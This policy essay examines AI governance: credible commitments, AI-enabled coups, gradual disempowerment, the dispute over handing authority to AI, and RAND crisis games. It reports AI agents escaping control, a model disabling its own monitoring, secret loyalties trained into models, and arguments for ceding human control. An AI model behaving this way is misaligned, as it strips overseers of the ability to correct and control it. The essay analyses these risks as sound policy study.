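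The incident channel could show whether the two powers can cooperate on something small, but they don't yet use the same name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government still used "AI" in its statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Under the White House's terminology, a ban on superintelligence would cover every chatbot, so negotiators of any of these four treaties would have to define their terms first.

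## Who will keep a commitment once power has shifted?

A government can pass a dividend law or sign a treaty in good faith and find ten years later that it would gain by breaking its word. Great powers can at least watch and threaten each other. A citizen who relies on her own government, or on a company that has become as powerful as one, needs some other reason to expect it to keep a promise once it no longer depends on her.

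### Why a sensible promise may not last

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government's best plan may stop being best once people have acted on it, even if the government's goals haven't changed. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people build there anyway, because they know the government will want to protect the houses once they exist.

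A promise not to seize AI profits has the same weakness. Suppose a company can spend 100 on a data centre that will bring in 160. The government promises to take only a quarter of that, which leaves the company with 120, a profit of 20. Once the data centre is running, the government could take all 160 instead of 40. A company that puts the chance of this above one in six won't build, and the government will get nothing. The government would therefore be better off if it were unable to seize the money.

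Concern for its reputation often gives a government enough reason to keep a promise not to seize investments. If a similar project comes along every year, and investors never return after a seizure, the government would lose 40 a year from next year onwards. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 400 today, far more than the 120 the government would gain by seizing. But if one AI company brings in 1,600, seizing everything gains the government 1,200, which is more than the 400 it would lose. Reputation also gives the government no reason to keep its promise if it expects AI to make outside investors unnecessary, because it then loses nothing by driving them away.

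### How England's kings became good borrowers

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, is the best-known account of a government that solved this problem. England's Stuart kings were unreliable borrowers who forced subjects to lend, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying his bankers. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, Parliament met every year, and from 1701 the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament had also just replaced a king, so later kings knew it could do so again. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

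Later historians have doubted that the new institutions mattered so much. Gregory Clark found in 1996 that returns on land and private lending barely changed in 1688, which suggests that private property was already secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh pointed out in 2006 that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades and varied with its wars. David Stasavage argued that the government's credibility depended on which party was in power. Many of its creditors were Whigs, while the Tories represented landowners, whose taxes paid the interest.

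Stasavage's account is probably the most useful for AI policy, because it implies that how well the same constitution protected lenders depended on who was in power. The king also had a strong reason to accept Parliament's terms, because he was at war with France and couldn't pay his army without the taxes Parliament approved.

### Rulers who need fewer people

A ruler with very capable AI might not need citizens' taxes or human soldiers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Anyone planning something that large has had to persuade many people that it was at least acceptable, and the same has been true of seizing a country. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduced the number of people needed to ten, that chance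 would be about 90%.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this protection. A head of state could deploy military and government systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train its models to have a secret loyalty, which those models could pass on to the next generation. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

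The main reason to doubt such a coup is that almost everyone would lose from it, including most generals, judges and rival executives, and many of them would have their own AI. 80,000 Hours accepts that coups almost never happen in mature democracies and that commercial competition might keep power spread out. It answers that AI progress could be too fast for institutions to adapt, and that people may not be able to see what is happening. The objection is convincing in the dispersed worlds, where rivals' systems would be good enough to detect a plot, but much weaker when one company's models are far ahead, because nobody else could reliably check them for secret loyalties.

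*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no one plots to take it from them. On this account, AI will outcompete people in almost every role, from factory work to companionship, and companies and governments that keep people in those roles will fall behind. A promise to citizens could then fail without anyone deciding to break it. Officials would ask AI to draft the laws and then to interpret them, and each step would look like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

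*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that gradual disempowerment would leave a few people in charge, rather than nobody, unless the AI systems are misaligned. People would still own the capital and could tax whatever AI systems earned. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would have truthful advisers to warn them, and the group is small enough to coordinate. The essay guesses that a world where AI is aligned and everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Defenders of the original argument reply that this depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its developer wants and approves of could still help society drift toward an outcome nobody would have chosen.

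The two outcomes are not very different for the citizen who was promised a dividend, because in both she depends on someone who doesn't need her work, taxes or obedience.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. But people react to what they expect, as they do when a rumour starts a run on a bank, so serious conflict over AI could begin well before AI takes most jobs. In an early sign of this, 57% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their community, according to a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Opposition works best while strikers and voters still have something to withhold, which is a reason to settle commitments early. Waiting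 until the problem is clearer and AI can help, as the essay on gradual disempowerment suggests, would give up some of that bargaining power.

### Five ways to bind a future ruler

If AI advances quickly and power becomes concentrated, none of the usual ways to make a promise last can restrain an actor who has already won. They can make it harder for anyone to reach that position, but each is also likely to fail in some other futures.

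The most obvious way to protect a promise is to put it in a constitution. An amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so any 13 states can block one. The fastest ratification, for the 1971 amendment that lowered the voting age, took 100 days, and most have taken far longer. Giving a detailed AI rule this much protection would be dangerous in a fast and dispersed world, where the rule could be badly wrong within months. Entrenchment also needs people who will defend it. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" could hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison thought they couldn't, and wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others.

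Many countries give an independent central bank control of interest rates, because politicians are tempted to promise low inflation and then cause a boom before an election. An AI regulator could have the same protections, such as long fixed terms for its leaders and its own income. It would be most likely to fail in the slow and concentrated world, where the dominant company would have years to hire its staff, supply its data and lobby over appointments. Even without such a company, legal protection may not be enough. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions despite laws meant to stop him.

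Spreading vetoes among several bodies makes capture harder. If an actor has a 20% chance of capturing each of five veto-holders, and the chances are independent, it has about a 0.03% chance of capturing all five. But if each veto-holder has an independent 15% chance of blocking a change that everyone else urgently needs, there is a 56% chance that at least one will block it. That could be disastrous in a fast and dispersed world. In a concentrated world, the captures may not be independent. 80,000 Hours imagines a company called Apex that holds three of the nine seats on a council overseeing American AI, but supplies AI advisers to the whole council. When the president proposes blocking an Apex merger, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal is quietly dropped.

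Handing over an asset now is safer than promising a payment later, which is why one might fill a public wealth fund early. The new owner no longer has to trust the old one, but still has to trust whoever can freeze the asset. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Shares are easy to transfer, but in a slow and concentrated world a dominant company can stop paying dividends, and if it ignores the courts, shareholders can't enforce their rights. Chips are harder to take back once they are in another country's data centres. They would still be useful in a fast and dispersed world, though not for long if the supplier stopped selling replacements.

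The newest idea is to have the AI systems themselves refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this, along with audits for secret loyalties, as a partial replacement for the soldiers and officials who might once have refused. It would have little downside in a stall or a slow and dispersed world, where several independent auditors could check each developer. But 1,000 copies of one model, unlike 1,000 soldiers, will probably all refuse or all obey, so the protection depends on whoever trains that model. In both concentrated worlds, that is the actor it is supposed to restrain. A legislature could also change the law first, as Germany's did in 1933. And in any world where alignment has failed, the instruction to refuse may have no effect.

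### What happened to two company pledges

Company pledges are usually even less secure. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the charity that controlled it. The promise cost little while such returns looked unlikely. In October 2025, when OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, it removed the cap and gave the charity about a quarter of the shares instead. The charity may do better under the new arrangement if OpenAI makes only ordinary profits. But OpenAI designed the cap for a future in which AI makes the company extraordinarily rich, and in that future the charity will now get about a quarter of the gains, whereas the cap would eventually have given it almost all of them.

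The charity did keep control of the company's board. OpenAI had planned to end that control, but changed its mind after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal powers over charities. The attorneys general didn't save the cap, but the charity probably wouldn't have kept control without them.

The other change was to Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 the company stopped promising to do so regardless of what its rivals did, and put more weight on publishing its plans and risk assessments. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors went ahead. He may well be right, but competitors were always likely to go ahead, and a promise that no longer applies when they do was never going to slow AI development.

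Companies do sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Written pledges also make it easier to see when a company backs down. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't stop a company from weakening its promises, but it does require the company to do so publicly.

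### The case against binding later generations

All this assumes that the promise deserves to last. Thomas Jefferson argued that laws should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not dispose of it for ever. He took the figure from mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He thought the power to repeal bad laws was not enough, because factions and bribery would obstruct a later majority that tried to use it.

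The US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it barred any amendment to that clause until the same year. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed. Without an end date, the clause might have protected the trade for much longer.

The political theorist Jon Elster gave the classic defence of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he won't be able to resist the Sirens' song. But in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster conceded that the people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others. Stephen Holmes offered a sturdier defence in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He argued that some rules give later generations more freedom, because voters can't decide anything until they have a settled way of voting. People who inherit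 working procedures can spend their time on other questions.

Holmes's argument supports entrenching elections, or the power of courts to hear complaints against AI companies, but it does little to support entrenching a compute threshold, which doesn't help people make decisions. A fast takeoff also changes the comparison with Ulysses, because the voters of 2028 would mostly be the same people who bound themselves in 2026. Jefferson's objection about generations would therefore hardly apply, though those voters might have learned as much in two years as his generations did in twenty. A ruler restrained by the old rules might also be the person most eager to raise Jefferson's objection.

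### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Giving AI permanent authority over society could bind later generations more tightly than any constitution, since they might be unable to take it back. Some people in the industry expect this whether or not they want it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who would prefer something else but "cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and says it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

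The argument became public on 25 November with Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Her sources said that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use once statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge".

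Rival executives had already spoken against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that efficiency and security were never good enough reasons to give up "legitimacy or self-determination". He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He distinguished this from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug, on which his view was "mixed". He accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without "actually doing anything different in their products", as quoted in Mills (2026), *Anthropic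 CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. But *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro, and all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. It is still unclear when automating a task becomes governing, and the comparison with self-driving cars doesn't settle it. Cars make millions of similar trips, so a city can measure their safety and take them off the road if they crash too often. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI system that sets a budget or commands an army, and a society that had let one do both might not be able to remove it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues, on the other hand, that refusing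 to hand control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake" because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Even someone who agreed would need to be very sure the AI was aligned, and could start by giving it powers that people could take back.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future* that the whole industry commit to limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. But as Constantin points out, the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what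 would happen to one that didn't. Until the companies settle those points, each can decide for itself whether it has kept the promise.

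## Which measures help in nearly every scenario?

A government can hire people who can test AI models before it decides how much authority AI should eventually have. Policy advisers often call such a step a "no-regret" measure, meaning it is worth taking in every scenario they have considered. Several organisations have tried to find out what governments should prepare by putting officials and experts through imagined AI crises and recording what the participants wished they had.

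### What players ask for in a crisis

RAND designed its Infinite Potential exercises on the assumption that the US government will make most of its AGI policy in response to crises. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, often playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. They discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then learn how it has developed, usually for the worse, and revise their advice. Note-takers record what the players needed to know, which capabilities they lacked and which plans they wished somebody had written.

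According to RAND's Rich Girven, RAND had run 52 of these sessions by October 2025, each using one of nine scenarios and together totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the number of simulations is now in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four game sessions that begin with a huge cyberattack, in which hijacked cars, drones and robots kill 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

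Before players knew who was responsible, they wanted to do incompatible things depending on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and move forces to forestall an attack on Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help to lock down networks. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. All four groups later wanted backup systems for essentials such as food and health care, and a back channel to China that diplomats had set up in advance.

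In another scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, then an American company says it has already succeeded and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety wanted an understanding with China. But players also stressed that the government needed its own ability to judge technical claims like the company's.

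The top request from the 119 participants in ten sessions about an AI-designed virus was for better disease surveillance and early warning, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In nearly all of 26 games about economic disruption, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could cope, according to Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*.

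*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, divides possible responses to AI into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most or all of its five scenarios for 2030, and "necessary bets", which mainly address one. An international system for monitoring AI incidents is in the first group, and an agreement that could enforce a moratorium on superintelligence is in the second. The paper followed a one-day exercise in Ottawa in March 2025, held by Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered the five scenarios. AI might stall, or it might become very capable but stop short of AGI. In the other three, there might be several superintelligent systems under human control, one under human control, or one that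 nobody controls.

### What the games can't show

Crisis games are good at exposing what a plan depends on. A team that wants to shut down every infected robot, for example, soon finds that it doesn't know which ones are vulnerable, that many may be foreign-made, and that the government has no quick way to coordinate with the companies that run them.

But a game can't show how likely the crisis is. It also can't show whether what players ask for would work, since players give up nothing by asking. RAND may let future players trace the cyberattack quickly, which would at least show whether that ability changes their decisions.

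The scenario also influences the answers. Players who faced a cyberattack asked for cyber defences, and players who faced a virus asked for disease surveillance. A crisis that unfolds over a week gives players little reason to ask for a better constitution. The choice of players matters too. In the four cyberattack sessions, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

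Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 runs of a different game, Intelligence Rising, over four years. They also concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. This is only a partial check, because their evidence is the facilitators' own experience and the designers of both games may have started with similar assumptions.

### Writing a story in which the policy works

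The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a test that takes less work, in which a policy's supporters write a plausible story where their proposal makes the world better. At each step they say what happens next and check that every government and company is still acting in its own interests. Unlike robust decision making, which looks for futures in which a policy fails, scenario scrutiny requires only one in which it succeeds.

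The group found a gap in its own plan this way. In its draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a system that could program better than the best humans. The writers then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, which also changed what they wanted governments to do now. The AI Futures Project later published a verification plan as part of Plan A.

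Other proposals have larger gaps. Anyone who wants the United States to "beat China" to AGI has to say what the country would do with a one-year lead, and anyone who wants to retrain office workers has to explain what happens when AI learns their new jobs too.

The group's most contentious example is a law that makes AI developers liable for harm. In its scenario, an American company is two months ahead of a Chinese rival and is using a system that speeds up its research 50-fold but may be misaligned. The company can keep using the system and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose the lead. A liability law would hardly affect that choice. A supporter could reply that the law is meant for ordinary misuse. The group accepts this, but would still want to know the probability of futures in which the law makes a difference.

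The test can also improve modest proposals. Suppose a law requires developers to report accidents, and a company reports that one of its models switched off its own monitoring software. Nobody at the regulator can tell whether this was a harmless bug, so an official calls the company, which says it has fixed the problem. To do more than take the company's word, the government needs engineers who can examine the model, the authority to send them in, and a plan for what to do if they find something dangerous.

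A policy that passes may still not be good. If a plan needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole plan has about an 11% chance of working. People also tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it in detail. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends writing several stories with different starting points. One reader of its proposal objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be the least realistic.

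### The measures that keep coming up

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants disagreed about when AGI would arrive and even about whether the term was useful, but broadly agreed that the government should prepare in ways that don't depend on the answers. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* draws similar lessons from its own scenarios, and *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds steps that individuals and companies can take.

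| Measure | Who recommends it | What they have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government | Federation of American Scientists; Centre for Future Generations; players in RAND's games | Officials who can test models and judge companies' claims |
| Incident reporting | Federation of American Scientists; Cass-Beggs and da Mota; Jackson | Secure channels for developers, and a way for the public to report AI misbehaviour |
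| Stronger security | Cass-Beggs and da Mota; Jackson; Centre for Future Generations; players in RAND's games | Better cyber defences, especially for power, water and communications |
| Research on verification | AI Futures Project; Cass-Beggs and da Mota, as a bet on scenarios with superintelligence | Ways to check that others are keeping an agreement |
| Plans and channels agreed before a crisis | Federation of American Scientists; Cass-Beggs and da Mota; Jackson; players in RAND's games | Emergency plans, regular exercises and contacts with rival governments |

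Research on verification has the least support as a no-regret measure, although the Centre for Future Generations calls the lack of verification a fundamental barrier to international agreements. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what software it is running.

These sources are also less independent than they appear in the table. Jackson works at RAND, RAND experts attended the meeting at the Capitol, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite earlier work by researchers at both RAND and the Centre for Future Generations. The sources' agreement shows that these measures are popular among people who study AI policy in Western think tanks, but an official in Beijing or Nairobi might list different ones.

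### Resilience to ordinary AI accidents

RAND's Rideout strategy prepares a country for a dangerous rival, while Jackson is more concerned with accidents. He draws on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices. Because AI agents act quickly and unpredictably inside such systems, Jackson expects damaging incidents to become a normal part of life and to reduce what a country gains from AI.

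On this view, the first country to develop advanced AI may not benefit most. Suppose the leader gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents, while a more careful country starts two years later, gains the same amount each year and loses 20. The careful country catches up eight years after the leader began, and its lead grows every year after that.

Many of Jackson's suggestions are simple. A person who lets an AI agent manage her money should keep some in an account that the agent can't reach. A company can limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't produce thousands of them. Data centres need a way to stop one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off everyone else. Power companies and other infrastructure operators should be able to go back to older or manual systems if they can no longer trust the AI, even though those systems cost money to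 maintain.

These fallbacks would also help in a slow and concentrated world. A hospital that can run without AI can refuse a dominant company's terms much more easily than one that would have to close its wards. If AI stalls, the fallbacks would still be useful in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

Jackson's argument has gaps, some of which he acknowledges. He leaves aside who gains and who loses, so a country could do well on his measure while most of its people end up worse off. His scenarios all assume that AI brings large benefits. Companies may also underinvest in protection if they expect trouble to reach them through a careless supplier anyway, so governments have a reason to coordinate the effort or set minimum standards.

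### When a no-regret measure does harm

Calling a measure "no-regret" means only that it does more good than harm in each scenario its supporters considered. The formal definition is stricter. A policy has zero regret only if it is the best available choice in every world, and none of these measures is.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter standard in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency and relations between rival powers stay stable enough to make that possible. A measure that undermines either condition shouldn't count as no-regret, even if it prevents accidents.

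One item on the Canadian list doesn't meet the "no regrets" standard, by the report's own account. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include the widespread adoption of reliable AI tools, but warn that extensive adoption could gradually push people out of decision-making in their scenario of very capable AI that falls short of AGI. Better reliability wouldn't prevent this and might speed it up, because people hand more decisions to a system they trust.

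Stronger security does little harm when it protects a water company, but protecting model weights is riskier because it can preserve a leader's advantage. In the Canadian scenario with several superintelligent systems, no single actor dominates, partly because rivals stole the weights and other crucial designs. With perfect security, one actor might have dominated. Weights still need protection, since criminals could steal them too, but a government that helps a company secure its models should also require access for independent inspectors.

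An autocrat can misuse technical expertise, because a team that can test models for safety can also choose the best one for monitoring dissidents. The Centre for Future Generations warns that AI could concentrate power inside the state. Parliaments, courts and public auditors should therefore have their own experts. The AI coordination centre that the Federation of American Scientists suggests raises the same concern. It would combine intelligence and planning from different agencies without controlling AI development, but a later president could try to give it that control.

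Incident reports can also help the wrong people. In a fast and dispersed world, a database of faults that developers haven't yet fixed would be very useful to attackers. In a slow and concentrated one, officials close to the dominant company might pass competitors' reports to it. Regulators could limit both dangers by restricting access to the technical details. They could still publish summaries, so that outsiders can see whether regulators are ignoring one company's accidents.

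Emergency plans often include a power to shut systems down, and players in two of RAND's four cyberattack sessions discussed the risks this poses to security and civil rights. For example, a government that can stop every self-driving car could use that power to keep people from reaching a protest. Such a power should expire quickly after each use, and the operators should keep records that a court can examine.

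Research on verification is fairly safe while it stays in the laboratory, and if AI stalls, the government loses only the research budget. Verification becomes dangerous if officials later use the equipment to watch ordinary users, or if they trust a weak method and sign a treaty that a rival can evade. A back channel to China would probably do serious harm in fewer scenarios. China could use it to mislead American officials, but China could also mislead them in other ways.

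### Are these measures too weak?

Critics can fairly say that measures acceptable to everyone will not be enough in the worst cases. An incident report doesn't stop a company that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a good emergency plan may be useless against a superintelligent system that has already escaped. Many of RAND's players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the rogue agents had spread widely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider prevention far safer than trying to contain such a system after it escapes.

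The usual reply is that modest measures make stronger ones possible. Political limits can change suddenly, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Centre for Future Generations fears that serious international cooperation on AI will become feasible only after a major incident. If so, leaders will have to use whatever is ready. The monitoring equipment in Plan A takes a year or two to develop, so a government that started work after the incident would not have it in time for a six-month takeoff. AI companies are also preparing for emergencies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, but a company's plan can't produce an agreement between governments.

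Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to implement both the no-regret measures and the bets as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the downsides of acting are modest compared with the stakes. The conventional approach would be to adopt the no-regret measures now and only prepare the bets. But some of their bets conflict, so a government can prepare for them all but can't fully carry them all out at once. For example, they suggest removing regulations that slow AI adoption if progress stalls, but also suggest international limits on adoption if AI becomes very capable and too many decisions pass to machines.

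Preparation could also become an excuse for not pursuing a treaty. A minister who has opened a testing institute and a hotline may feel that she has dealt with AI. Suppose that without preparation there is a 40% chance that governments will attempt a treaty in time and a 10% chance that it will work if they do, so the overall chance of success is 4%. If preparation halves the chance of an attempt but raises the chance that the treaty works to 50%, the overall chance still rises to 10%. In this example, preparation would lower the overall chance only if complacency cut the chance of an attempt from 40% to below 8%.
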